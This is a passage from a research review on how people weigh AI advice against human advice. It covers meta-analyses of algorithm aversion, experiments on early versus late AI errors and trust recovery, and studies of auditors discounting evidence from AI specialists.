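The average aversion disappears when the human alternative is not an expert. This helps explain why Logg and colleagues found appreciation, since their algorithm mostly competed with ordinary people. A radiologist comparing an AI system with a second radiologist, however, is comparing it with an expert. But an AI system that raises flags and leaves the decision to a person probably counts as having limited autonomy, and for such systems the average aversion is indistinguishable from zero. These are comparisons across studies, so other differences between the studies may account for some of the results.

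Aversion also shrank over time, from −0.42 in 2015–2019 to −0.12 in the most recent period. That period is labeled as running to 2025, but the newest publication in the data is from 2023, so the data don't cover today's AI systems.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 people to find a rule that predicts whether people prefer AI or humans. They propose that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and don't think the task requires attention to the individual case. When both conditions held, the average effect was d = 0.27 in favour of AI. Otherwise, it was d = −0.50, in favour of humans.

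Screening payments for fraud might meet both conditions, while diagnosing a patient might fail the second. But the rule is loose. In the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, 80% of effects under the favourable conditions are expected to fall between −0.14 and 0.67 even after outliers are removed, so some of these studies should still find aversion. Replacing either or both conditions with ratings of how analytical or emotional the task was did not produce a rule that predicted appreciation.

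Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 effects from more than 119,000 people and found a "small, decreasing reluctance" to accept AI. They counted favourable attitudes, intentions and first use as acceptance. Someone can accept a system in all these ways and still reject many of its correct flags.

These three meta-analyses are not fully independent, since they draw on overlapping fields of research. They also disagree in places. Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion was strongest toward robots, whereas Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body. Such disagreement is a reason for caution about any single subgroup result, including those most relevant to checking work.

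### Beliefs about ability and dislike of machines

People who prefer humans because they think the AI is less capable may simply be mistaken about its accuracy, or may be right. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates this from a dislike of machines that would remain even if the AI were known to be equally good. In the model, an evaluator sees some evidence about the quality of a piece of work and combines it with her beliefs about whoever produced it:

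aversion = w × (μH − μA) + (cA − cH)

Here μH and μA are how capable she believes humans and AI systems to be, and cH and cA are how much she dislikes accepting work from each. The weight w is the share of her judgement that rests on prior beliefs. If those beliefs about quality have precision τq and the evidence has precision τη (precision here meaning the inverse of the variance, not the share of flags that are real), then

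w = τq / (τq + τη)

Suppose a security analyst believes that human colleagues produce work 10 points better than an AI system's on some scale, and dislikes neither. If the evidence is as precise as her prior beliefs, the weight on those beliefs, w, is 0.5 and she marks the AI system's work down by 5 points. If the evidence is nine times as precise, w is 0.1 and the penalty is 1 point. Making a flag easier to check gives her more precise evidence, so it would reduce aversion that comes from beliefs about ability but not aversion that comes from dislike.

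### What people say and what they do

Zehnle and colleagues found that, in studies since 2020, judgements about qualities such as competence no longer favoured humans over AI (d = 0.02), but feelings (d = −0.17) and behaviour (d = −0.19) still did. Qin and colleagues likewise found that appreciation of AI was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. These gaps are another reason to count how often people follow the advice instead of relying on a staff survey.

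The gap between judgements and behaviour might be smaller in paid work. Zehnle and colleagues conclude that effects shrink in more realistic experiments, but the individual comparisons are weak evidence for this. Aversion averaged −0.16 when people had a real stake in their answers and −0.22 when they did not. It averaged −0.25 in field settings and −0.21 elsewhere. Neither difference is statistically significant, and only 21 of the 440 effects came from the field.

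### Lay people and professionals

Logg and colleagues compared 70 professionals, most of them working in US national security, with 301 members of the public recruited online. Both groups guessed a person's weight and estimated the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The public gave advice more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, while the professionals gave advice little weight whatever its label.

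By the definitions used here, the professionals under-relied on the advice but were not averse to algorithms. When the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. Getting the same advice from a human colleague would not have helped much.

However, the evidence on accuracy comes from only three forecasts, and the advice was badly wrong on one of them, giving a 12% probability to sanctions that the United States imposed days before the deadline. The professionals were also older on average and almost all men, so expertise was not the only difference between the groups. Experiments with auditors, by contrast, have found aversion specifically to AI advice.

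Expertise does not always make people ignore advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point a target-identification task. The cadets answered once, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may be responsible, but say they cannot prove it. Only 45% of the cadets invited took part, and cadets are not yet experienced officers.

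### Recent experiments that found no difference

Some of the newest experiments have found no aversion to machine advice. Antoniou tested her model on 349 people in Britain in March 2025. Participants judged whether answers to five economics questions were correct, earning £0.50 for each right judgement. Three groups saw the same answers, but one read that human economists had written them, another read that AI chatbots had, and the third saw no source.

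Antoniou scored each person by subtracting the number of answers they judged incorrect from the number they judged correct, on a scale from −5 to 5. Answers with the human label scored 0.26 higher on questions that called for opinion or judgement and 0.12 lower on more mathematical questions, but neither difference was statistically significant. On the mathematical questions, however, people approved more answers when they saw any source, human or AI, than when they saw none.

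Antoniou's study is closer to checking work than most consumer experiments, because people assessed finished answers. But it was too small to rule out a modest aversion. Antoniou estimates that it had only about a 52% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.34, and the average effect in Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis is smaller than that. Her equivalence test on the mathematical questions treated any difference below 1.5 points as negligible. Judging by the reported standard errors, 1.5 points is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, or three times the meta-analytic average. She also notes that aversion might reappear when people must hand a decision to an algorithm and may regret the result.

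Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, had 295 people decide whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from humans or from AI, which was right exactly half the time. The label made no significant difference to how often people agreed with the guidance or how accurate they were:

| | AI label | Human label |
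|---|---|---|
| Agreed with correct guidance (of 40) | 30.5 | 30.2 |
| Agreed with wrong guidance (of 40) | 17.9 | 16.7 |
| Share of faces judged correctly | 66% | 67% |

Participants with the AI label went against correct guidance about 24% of the time. They were no more accurate than an earlier group who had worked without guidance (67%), as one might expect when half the guidance is wrong. The label may still have affected some of them. Pearson and colleagues found that, among people who received AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Trust in humans had no such effect on people who received human guidance. Participants' pay did not depend on their accuracy.

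*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalyzed a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues and found that lay people revised their beliefs by similar amounts whether the same advice was labeled as coming from a human or an AI.

### Whether following the advice would have been right

Most of this research measures preferences between humans and machines, and a preference for humans is under-reliance only if the machine's advice was better. The AI was superior to the human in only 35 of Zehnle and colleagues' 440 effects, and its relative performance was not coded in 275. When an AI system's accuracy is unknown, no one can show that a person who prefers a doctor is making a mistake.

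Dietvorst and colleagues, and Logg and colleagues in the experiment with 314 earlier estimates, show that people would have done better, on average, by relying more on the algorithm. Pearson and colleagues know which pieces of guidance were right, but their participants were more accurate overall than the guidance, which is also the problem with the hotel-review experiment.

Changing only the label on the advice makes the situation less realistic. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* points out that a human adviser whose recommendations match an AI system's is not a typical human adviser. People and AI systems make different mistakes in practice. A code reviewer may have good reason to treat a colleague's warning differently from a scanner's, even if both are right equally often, because the colleague understands what the code is for and the scanner might not.

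The choices in these experiments also differ from routine checking. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants chose a forecaster once for all the remaining rounds, whereas an analyst decides about each flag separately, can investigate it first, and may see hundreds of false flags for every real one. None of the label experiments described here reproduces that combination of conditions.

According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), earlier experiments confined advice to fixed formats, such as a yes-or-no cue or a static explanation. They therefore provide little evidence about how people respond to AI systems that can argue back. In a conversation, a reviewer can ask why the system flagged an item and judge its competence from the answers, but a fluent system may also persuade her when it is wrong.

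## Experiments on early errors and lasting first impressions

In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who saw a forecasting model make mistakes became less willing to use it, but the researchers did not vary when the mistakes appeared. If early mistakes reduce trust more than later ones, reviewers could keep rejecting an AI system's flags long after its developer has fixed the faults that made them sceptical.

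Experiments usually show each group of participants the same AI outputs in a different order. One group sees the errors first and another sees them last, and the researchers compare how much each group trusts the system or follows its advice. Since both groups see the same errors, any difference at the end has to come from the order.

If a reviewer sees ten false flags and then ten correct ones from a system that stayed the same throughout, her best estimate of its precision is about 50%, regardless of the order of the flags. If she has reason to think that someone updated the system after the tenth flag, only the last ten flags are evidence about the current version, and her estimate should be much higher. Early errors should therefore count as much as late ones or less, and it is hard to justify counting them more.

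### Experts and novices checking insect labels

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed 111 people 40 photographs of insects and spiders, each with a label from a simulated AI system. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. About half the participants had at least a year of university coursework in entomology, and the others knew little or nothing about it. Within each group, some people saw all the right labels first and others saw all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7 after every five photographs. The study took about 20 minutes.

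The order of the labels made no significant difference to the novices' trust. They overestimated the system's accuracy either way, apparently because they couldn't spot its errors. Among the experts, those who started with the wrong labels reported much lower trust on average. Experts who started with correct labels lost trust as the errors accumulated, but those who started with wrong labels gained very little as the system improved. In written comments, 21 of the 28 experts who started with correct labels said their trust had fallen, while only 8 of the 27 who started with wrong labels said theirs had risen. Another 11 of those 27 said they did not trust the system at all, and 5 said their trust had fallen, although the last 19 labels were all correct. One participant noticed the improvement but had already given up on the system.

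The difference in average trust is weaker evidence than it seems. People who see the errors first have seen a lower share of right labels for most of the session, so their average trust should be lower even if they weigh every label equally. Someone whose trust matched the share of right labels so far would average about 80% over the eight ratings if the right labels came first and about 17% if the wrong labels came first. In either order, their trust would be 47.5% by the last photograph.

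The estimates people made at the end are a fairer test, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 labels. Experts who had seen the errors first still estimated the system's accuracy to be significantly lower than experts who had seen them last. On a standard trust questionnaire, also given at the end, the effect of order narrowly missed significance across all participants (p = 0.055).

It is unclear whether this was under-reliance. The system was wrong more often than right, so distrusting it was sensible. Nourani and colleagues also measured trust and perceived accuracy, not how often experts rejected correct labels.

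### Kitchen rules and the benefits of a bad start

The same research group later used a real AI system. In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues asked 110 students to check whether kitchen staff were following a list of rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The students searched 30 cooking videos with a tool that recognised actions and objects, and they could watch any video to check the tool's results. Four of the rules involved things the tool recognised well, and four involved things it recognised badly. Half the students started with the rules it handled well, and the other half started with those it handled badly. Some students also saw explanations of the tool's answers.

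Students who saw the system's weaknesses first later underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at, and they were less sure of their estimates. But they made fewer mistakes about the rules. The researchers conclude that students who saw the strengths first came to rely on the system too much. Order accounted for about 6% of the variation in both mistakes and estimates, after controlling for other factors. Explanations made no significant difference to either.

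A bad start thus made people too pessimistic about the system but more accurate at their work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the system performs later. Suspicion helped in this task because half the rules involved the system's weaknesses. If an update had removed those weaknesses, the same suspicion would only have slowed students down or led them to reject right answers.

The evidence about reliance is indirect. Logs showed no significant difference between the two orders in how many searches students made per rule or how long they took. The claim that one group relied more on the system is based on students' mistakes and on how much they said they had used the explanations.

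Order affected these students even though they were not experts, whereas it had not affected the novices in the insect study. This is probably because anyone can see whether a person in a video is cutting a pineapple, but few people can recognise a metalmark butterfly. In the insect study, Nourani and colleagues suggested that novices might react as experts did if they could judge the errors.

If that is right, early errors should matter most to professionals who can recognise them. Professionals can also see errors where there are none, because a correct flag looks just like a false alarm until someone can confirm it. Most of the cancers whose flags were overruled in the British screening study would have looked like false alarms at the time. Users could therefore form a bad first impression of a system that had not performed badly.

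### Good and bad advice over several days

Most of these experiments last less than half an hour, but *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) followed 201 people through three sessions held two days apart. In each session, participants searched twice for a house that met several requirements, such as a maximum rent and a place near a supermarket. Only one of the 12 houses on the site met them all. Participants could ask an AI system for a suggestion and check the house's details before submitting it. Within a session, the system was either always right or always wrong, and eight groups of about 25 people covered every possible sequence of right and wrong sessions.

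Among people with only one good session, those who had it first reported higher average trust than those who had it last (p = 0.013). Tolmeijer and colleagues see this as evidence that first impressions matter. But the average covers all three sessions, and people whose only good session came last gave two of their three ratings after seeing only bad advice. Among people with two good sessions, the order made no significant difference.

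The more informative group had a bad session followed by two good ones. Its trust rose significantly after the second session and again after the third, although Tolmeijer and colleagues had predicted that it would not recover. They suggest that people may forgive early mistakes if the system seems to be learning.

People's behavior on their last search followed a similar pattern. The table covers the four groups whose third session was good, with headcounts calculated from the reported proportions.

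| Sessions with right advice | People | Asked the system on the last search | Submitted its suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third only | 24 | 15 | 11 |
| Second and third | 26 | 18 | 13 |
| First and third | 24 | 14 | 13 |
| All three | 26 | 18 | 16 |

Starting with bad advice had not put people off asking the system for help four days later. On the last search, 33 of the 50 people who had started with bad advice asked for help, compared with 32 of the 50 who had started with good advice. Of those who asked, the people who had started with bad advice accepted the right suggestion less often (24 of 33, against 29 of 32). This difference could be due to chance, and the groups with a bad start had also seen more bad advice overall. About a fifth of the people who began the study did not finish it. If the bad advice drove some of them away, these figures understate its effect.

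Recovery was relatively easy here because participants could open the suggested house and see that it met every requirement. Pareek (2024) points out that better accuracy can restore trust only if users can detect it, and that even then trust often stays below its original level. An auditor who can't tell for years whether a flag was right has much less chance to notice an improvement.

### The dispute over early and late errors

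*When Algorithms Err* (Kim, Yang and Zhang, 2023) reports two experiments that give the clearest support for the idea that early errors reduce reliance more than later ones. Participants used a predictive algorithm that made a substantial error. Their reliance fell substantially and stayed down when the error came soon after they started using the algorithm, but fell less, and only temporarily, when it came after a long period of use.

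In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) also found that trust fell after an error, but not for long. They had 208 people judge 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Stated trust dropped whether the error came early or late, then quickly recovered. Reliance on the advice dropped significantly only after an early error, and it also recovered.

Part of this pattern can occur without bias. Suppose a user starts with no strong opinion, as if she had seen the system be right once and wrong once. Her estimate of its accuracy is 50%. If its next answer is wrong, her estimate falls to 1/3, a drop of 17 points. If it first gives 20 right answers, her estimate rises to 21/22, and an error then lowers it to 21/23, a drop of only 4 points. An early error should lower her estimate more because she has less experience to weigh against it. But if the error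 comes first and 20 right answers follow, her estimate should still end up at 21/23, or 91%. A sharp drop after an early error is therefore reasonable, but it shouldn't persist after many right answers. Kahr and colleagues' participants behaved more like this ideal user than Kim and colleagues' participants did.

Other researchers have found that late errors damage trust more than early ones. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, had 364 people imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. An AI system classified 14 images. For most participants, it wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous, an error that was either severe or mild. That image came first, last, or somewhere in between. At the end, people rated their trust in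 the system from 1 to 5.

Average trust was slightly higher when the error came first (3.11) than when it came last (3.01). Combining lateness with severity had a larger effect. Trust averaged 2.72 after a severe error on the last image and 3.35 after a mild one. A severe late error lowered trust significantly compared with other conditions only in the military setting. The significant comparisons that Freel and colleagues list do not include the most relevant one, between a severe error on the first image and one on the last.

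Findings on robots are also inconsistent. According to Freel and colleagues, one experiment found that a robot's failure at the end of a task lowered trust more than an earlier failure, while Rossi and colleagues found that severe errors did more harm at the beginning. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite work by Desai and colleagues in which early unreliability also had the larger effect.

### Why the results differ

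Some of the disagreement is explained by when researchers ask about trust. Freel and colleagues asked only once, after the last image. People who saw the error on that image had just watched the system fail, while those who saw it on the first image had since watched the system get 13 in a row right. Several moderators who saw a severe error on the first image wrote that their opinion had improved as the system classified the rest correctly. The effect of a late error has no time to fade in this design, so the experiment can show that recent errors are vivid but not that they do lasting damage. Comparing how long the effects of early and late errors last would require tracking people for the same number of items after each error.

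The results also depend on whether researchers measure attitudes or behaviour. Kahr and colleagues' participants trusted the algorithm less after a late error but did not rely on it significantly less. A small student project at the Berlin University Alliance found that trust was lower after a late error than after an early one, but the weight of advice did not differ.

Severity probably affects how easily people forgive an early error. In the military setting, some participants who saw a severe error first stayed wary even though all the later outputs were correct. One of them reasoned that the system could still make serious mistakes and that humans should always check it, which justifies checking its outputs but not dismissing them.

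Control over how to use the AI may also matter. In *When Algorithms Err*, the timing of the error no longer had a significant effect when users had more control over how they used the predictions. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, which despite its title summarises research on error timing led by Kim, reports that people who could adjust how much they depended on the AI were more satisfied and more willing to rely on it. Control may help because people who have to take or leave the predictions may stop using them after an early error and never see the system do well, while people who can give them a little weight keep receiving evidence of how it performs. Reviewers who handle flags one at a time usually have this kind of control, so they may be less prone to lasting distrust than people who have to adopt or reject a whole system. But a reviewer who mutes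 a noisy tool loses that source of evidence.

Deliberately showing people a system's weaknesses can have effects similar to an accidental early error. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) reports a study of 234 people in which participants critically examined an AI system in a debugging exercise. The researchers hoped this would help participants judge when to rely on the system. Instead, participants relied on it less, possibly because the exercise had exposed its weaknesses early.

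### Learning from feedback over many rounds

Feedback is another likely cause of the differences, because people can change their minds about a system only if they find out when it was right. *The Confidence Equation*, from the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six studies in which people estimated companies' credit ratings with AI advice. Over 30 rounds in three sessions, they made a first estimate, saw the AI system's estimate, and could revise their own. They also learned how accurate they and the system had been.

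Reliance on the system increased with experience, and so did accuracy. Participants' first estimates also moved closer to the system's, which suggests that they were learning its approach to judging companies. This makes the weight of advice harder to interpret over long periods, because a person who has already learned that approach has less room to adjust their estimate when the advice appears.

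Even so, most people ended up closer to their own first estimate than to the AI's. Those who moved further towards the AI made smaller errors, so most would probably have gained by relying on it more. People favoured their own estimates slightly more when the advice came from a human. Full-time employees behaved in broadly the same way.

When participants also saw the previous year's credit rating, they were much more likely to follow the AI if its figure was close to that rating. When the two conflicted, participants tended to rely on their own judgement. An auditor might react the same way to a flag on an account that looked fine last year, even though the system may have detected a change since then.

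These studies show that feedback can build reliance on a useful system. They did not give some participants a worse start than others, so they can't show how much feedback it takes to undo a bad start.

### Carrying beliefs to a new task or a new model

People may also judge an AI system on one task by how it performed on another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated assistant for three tasks in varying order. The assistant was right 30% of the time at finding grammar mistakes, 60% at planning a day trip and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

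Participants' opinions of the assistant partly carried over from one task to the next. When they thought the assistant was 10 points more accurate at the end of one task, they expected it to be about 3 points more accurate at the start of the next. The estimate was about 4 points in a simpler statistical model. People who thought the assistant was more accurate also let it answer more often.

Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in counting any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. An assistant that fails at one task may well be poorly built in general, and participants could not know that its accuracy had been fixed separately for each task. Some of the apparent carry-over may also come from people who rate everything highly, although the main model partly accounts for this. The experience itself probably played a part, because the assistant's actual accuracy in the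 previous task also predicted people's next starting belief when the researchers left the earlier beliefs out of the model.

Within each task, people changed their minds too slowly. The researchers compared them with an ideal learner, who after each answer changes her estimate by

(outcome − current estimate) / (n₀ + t)

The outcome is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if wrong, and t is the number of answers seen so far. n₀ is the strength of the starting belief, expressed as a number of earlier observations. Participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as this formula prescribes.

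Suppose a reviewer believes that 15% of a system's flags are real, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen ten flags. The system is then updated, and every second flag is now real. If a flag is worth checking when its chance of being real is at least 25%, as in the 10,000-item example, an ideal learner would reach that level after 4 flags. A half-speed learner, who moves half as far each time, would need about 10. If the old belief were as firm as if it rested on 100 flags, the ideal learner would need 40 flags and the half-speed learner about 96. Slow learning would delay the recovery of the reviewer's trust without preventing it, provided that she keeps checking flags and finds out which are real. The same slowness would make people late to notice that a good system has become worse, which leads to over-reliance.

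Biswas and colleagues' participants used the same assistant throughout, so the results don't show whether distrust passes from an old model to its successor. Their paper cites an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. This effect might be stronger for a successor, which usually has the same developer, interface and job as the model it replaces. But a clearly announced new version also gives people a reason to reconsider, as the apparent improvement of the house-search system may have done.

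If the carry-over between tasks also applied to new versions, a reviewer who thought 30 points less of the old model would initially expect about 9 points less of the new one. This would matter mainly when the flags are only just worth checking. The figure is only a guess, because none of these experiments replaced a poor model with an openly announced successor.

### How long the effects have lasted

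The evidence for lasting distrust comes from single sessions. In the insect and kitchen studies, the effects of a bad start were still measurable after about 20 minutes. Kim and colleagues found that reliance fell and stayed lower for the rest of a laboratory experiment.

Over several days, the evidence points more towards recovery. Participants in Tolmeijer and colleagues' study had a bad first session with the house-search system and then two good ones, and four days after the bad session they trusted the system more than they had at the start. None of the experiments described here shows distrust lasting for weeks after a system has improved, so any claim that a poor first version will lead auditors or security reviewers to dismiss better later versions for months or years is an extrapolation.

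The extrapolation could be wrong in either direction. Distrust might last longer at work than in an experiment, because staff hear colleagues' complaints, seldom learn which dismissed flags were real, and can stop looking at the flags altogether. It might also fade, because months of use provide far more evidence than an experiment with 14 images or 40 insects. Records of systems in use cover these longer periods. They include hospitals where rejection rates fell over time and software maintainers who changed their view of AI bug reports, but the systems, users and work often changed at the same time.

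## Experiments with auditors

Auditors often have to judge figures that nobody can observe directly, such as how much a bank will lose on its loans or what a patent is worth. The client's management produces an estimate, and the audit firm may ask its own valuation specialist for another. If the two conflict, the auditor decides how large a correction, called an adjustment, to propose.

Managers often have reasons to prefer figures that make profits look higher, and the AI specialist's evidence can show that those figures are too optimistic. An auditor who discounts that evidence ends up closer to management's figure, so doubting the specialist makes the audit more lenient in this task, even though it may feel like caution.

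Wang (2026) explains in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* that under auditing standards, a client's disagreement carries no weight unless it comes with new evidence. When both sides have evidence, the standards don't settle the question, and the auditor has to weigh the evidence. Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, have found that auditors frequently fail to consider contrary evidence even from human specialists.

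### The same evidence from a person and from an AI system

*Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) tested whether auditors discount evidence against management's estimates more when it comes from AI. All the auditors received the same evidence, but some read that it came from a human specialist at their firm and others that it came from the firm's AI system. Those who read that it came from the AI system proposed smaller adjustments, particularly when management had based its estimate on relatively objective inputs.

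*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 working paper, describes an experiment with 170 audit seniors from the four largest accounting firms, who had about four years' experience on average. Each played the lead auditor of a fictional bank. A bank sets aside an allowance for loans it expects to go bad, and a smaller allowance means a higher reported profit. The allowance depends partly on the value of the property borrowers have pledged. Property prices had risen since the last appraisals, so both the bank and the audit firm raised their estimates of the property's value, but the bank raised its estimates more. By the audit firm's figures, the bank's profit was $28 million too high.

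The working paper also varied how the bank had updated its property values. In the structured version, the bank applied market price data to every property in the same way. In the other, loan officers and analysts used their own judgement and a variety of methods. The structured process looked more objective but was just as open to manipulation, since management could raise the value of every property by choosing a more favourable price index.

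| Average proposed adjustment, 2019 version | Human specialist | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Bank used a structured process | $19.81 million | $11.20 million |
| Bank relied on staff judgement | $22.13 million | $19.94 million |

An auditor who fully accepted the firm's evidence would have proposed a $28 million adjustment. When the bank's process was structured, auditors proposed 71% of that amount if the evidence came from a human specialist, but only 40% if it came from an AI system. When the bank relied on staff judgement, the source of the evidence made no significant difference.

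Auditors rated the bank's evidence more highly when the bank had used a structured process, whether or not the contradicting evidence came from an AI system. But the higher rating led to significantly smaller adjustments only among auditors who had the AI system's evidence. They set that evidence aside more readily when the bank's evidence looked strong, rather than rejecting it in every case.

The finding that aversion depends on the bank's process is fragile. The researchers excluded 29 of the 199 participants because they could not correctly identify the source of the evidence or the bank's method. The difference between the two versions of the case is just significant without these participants (p ≈ 0.05) but not significant with them (p ≈ 0.32). These p-values are two-tailed, about double the one-tailed values in the paper. Such exclusions can also make the groups less comparable, because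 some versions of a case may be easier to misread than others.

Participants were more concerned about the AI system's expertise than about the human specialist's, and they thought management would be harder to persuade with the AI system's evidence. Either view might explain why they discounted it, but the results were similar when the researchers controlled for either one. Participants also reported these views after choosing an adjustment, so they may have been justifying that choice.

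The worry about persuading management may be exaggerated. In an experiment described by the Wisconsin School of Business, financial managers valued a patent and then received a different valuation from their auditors, who had relied on either a person or an AI system. Cassandra Estep, one of the researchers, told Emory Business that managers were willing to accept the auditors' adjustments, though this arguably went against their interest in optimistic figures.

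### Brief and detailed explanations

In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) asked whether auditors rely on the source of evidence mainly when they have little other information. They gave 98 audit managers a case about a fictional car and property insurer that had set aside $560 million for claims. The audit firm's specialist, again either a person or an AI system, estimated $588 million.

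The dispute was about how much people would drive after the pandemic. Management expected travel to stay 16% below its historical level, while the specialist expected only 10% below, which would mean more accidents and claims. Some managers received a brief memo on the specialist's methods and assumptions. Others received the same memo with an extra section on the factors behind the travel forecast.

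| Average proposed adjustment | Human specialist | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Brief memo | $19.20 million | $12.76 million |
| Detailed memo | $15.74 million | $16.66 million |

With the brief memo, auditors proposed $6.4 million less when the evidence came from the AI system (p ≈ 0.04), but the gap disappeared with the detailed memo. The brief-memo result supports the earlier loan-loss experiment. Commerford and Holman included the roughly 18% of managers who misidentified the specialist, so the result does not depend on excluding them.

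The evidence that a more detailed memo closes the gap is weaker. Neither the $3.9 million rise for the AI system (p ≈ 0.20) nor the $3.5 million fall for the human specialist (p ≈ 0.27) is significant on its own, and the test of whether detail affected the two sources differently gives p ≈ 0.09. The paper's main test is significant, but it compares only the two groups that received the brief memo.

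About half of the gap closed because auditors relied more on the AI system, and the other half because they relied less on the human specialist. If this pattern is real, auditors with the brief memo may have deferred too much to the specialist as well as dismissed the AI system too readily. A researcher who treats reliance on human advice as the correct level would then overstate how much auditors under-rely on AI.

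In Antoniou's terms, the result suggests that auditors doubted the AI system's ability. If they had simply disliked taking evidence from a machine, a longer memo should not have helped.

### Doubts about one's own skills

Audit firms now heavily emphasize data analytics and AI, which many experienced auditors consider their weak points. In *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) argue that these auditors discount AI-supported advice to protect their sense of professional worth.

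Their case concerned a discount rate, the percentage used to convert future income into a value today. An asset that earns $10 million a year forever is worth $100 million at a rate of 10% and $125 million at 8%. Management had proposed an aggressive rate, and the audit firm's valuation specialist pointed this out in every version of the case. The advice differed only in whether the specialist had relied heavily on AI to produce it.

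Before reading the case, some auditors wrote about their strongest professional skills and others about their weakest. According to *Study* (Moone, 2026), an article from the University of Illinois's business school, the auditors thought the exercise was unrelated to the case. They worked with pen and paper at Dutch audit firms and training events.

Auditors who had written about their weakest skills, which often included digital ones, gave less weight to a specialist's advice when the specialist had relied heavily on AI. They also rated this specialist as less competent and the advice as poorer, although the qualifications and conclusions were the same. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not discount the advice. A second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about what they had seen on their way to work. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave the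 AI-supported advice more weight than this group did.

The specialist was a person in every condition, and these auditors discounted the specialist too, which suggests that having a colleague pass on an AI system's findings may not overcome aversion.

Someone who has just written about her poor grasp of data analytics might reasonably hesitate to rely on work she cannot check, even if her pride is not wounded. But self-regard also seems to play some part, because writing about strengths taught the auditors nothing about AI and still increased their reliance on it compared with the neutral exercise.

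The exercise is unproven as a remedy because the advice was good in every condition. If writing about their strengths makes auditors just as receptive to bad AI-supported advice, the exercise would replace under-reliance with over-reliance. Peecher and colleagues recommend the exercise alongside training in AI, which is more likely to help auditors tell good advice from bad.

### Fixed and learning algorithms

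Auditors also respond to how their firm describes an AI system. Ulla and Commerford's working paper *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* (2023) compared fixed algorithms with ones that adapt to new data. A fixed algorithm is more predictable and easier to document, which matters to auditors. An adaptive algorithm can respond to changing conditions, but its workings may be harder to follow.

In the first experiment, 100 auditors with an average of 7.5 years' experience assessed an oil and gas company's patent. The company had already recorded a loss of $13.2 million on it. The audit firm's system predicted lower revenue from the patent, which would increase the loss by $10.5 million. Some auditors read that the system's algorithms were fixed, and others read that they could learn.

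The patent's value depended on future natural gas prices. Some auditors saw four price forecasts that moved steadily, while others saw volatile, conflicting forecasts. The average forecast for each year was the same for both groups.

| Average proposed adjustment | Fixed algorithm | Learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Steady price forecasts | $6.73 million | $5.74 million |
| Volatile price forecasts | $4.97 million | $6.59 million |

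When prices were uncertain, auditors moved their own estimates 63% of the way toward the learning system's estimate and 47% of the way toward the fixed system's. When prices were steady, they moved slightly further toward the fixed system's estimate, though that difference could easily be chance. The difference under uncertainty is also weak evidence on its own (p ≈ 0.12), and the test of whether uncertainty changed the auditors' preference gives p ≈ 0.09.

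For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 145 people with business degrees online. Participants estimated the patent's value, saw a system's estimate that was always 20% lower, and could then revise their own, which let the researchers measure weight of advice directly. When prices were uncertain, participants again gave more weight to the learning algorithm.

The Accounting Review has since published the research. Gies Business' *Study* (2025) summarises the same finding and quotes Ulla as saying that how a firm describes its systems can significantly influence how much people rely on them. Describing an AI system as able to learn could reduce under-reliance when the system does adapt well. But participants read only that the algorithm could learn and saw no record of its performance, so such a description could also make people rely too much on a system that has learned the wrong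 thing.

These experiments show that auditors distinguish between kinds of algorithm, so a single figure for aversion to "AI" may not apply to the system a particular firm uses. The experiments don't measure algorithm aversion, because nobody received the advice from a human specialist.

### Sophisticated tools and pressure from above

A tool's reputation can also push auditors towards management's view. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* reports an experiment in which 84 auditors assessed the value of a client's business unit. Management had concluded that the unit was worth enough to avoid recording a loss, but the researchers had planted errors and inconsistencies in the case that implied management's figure was too high.

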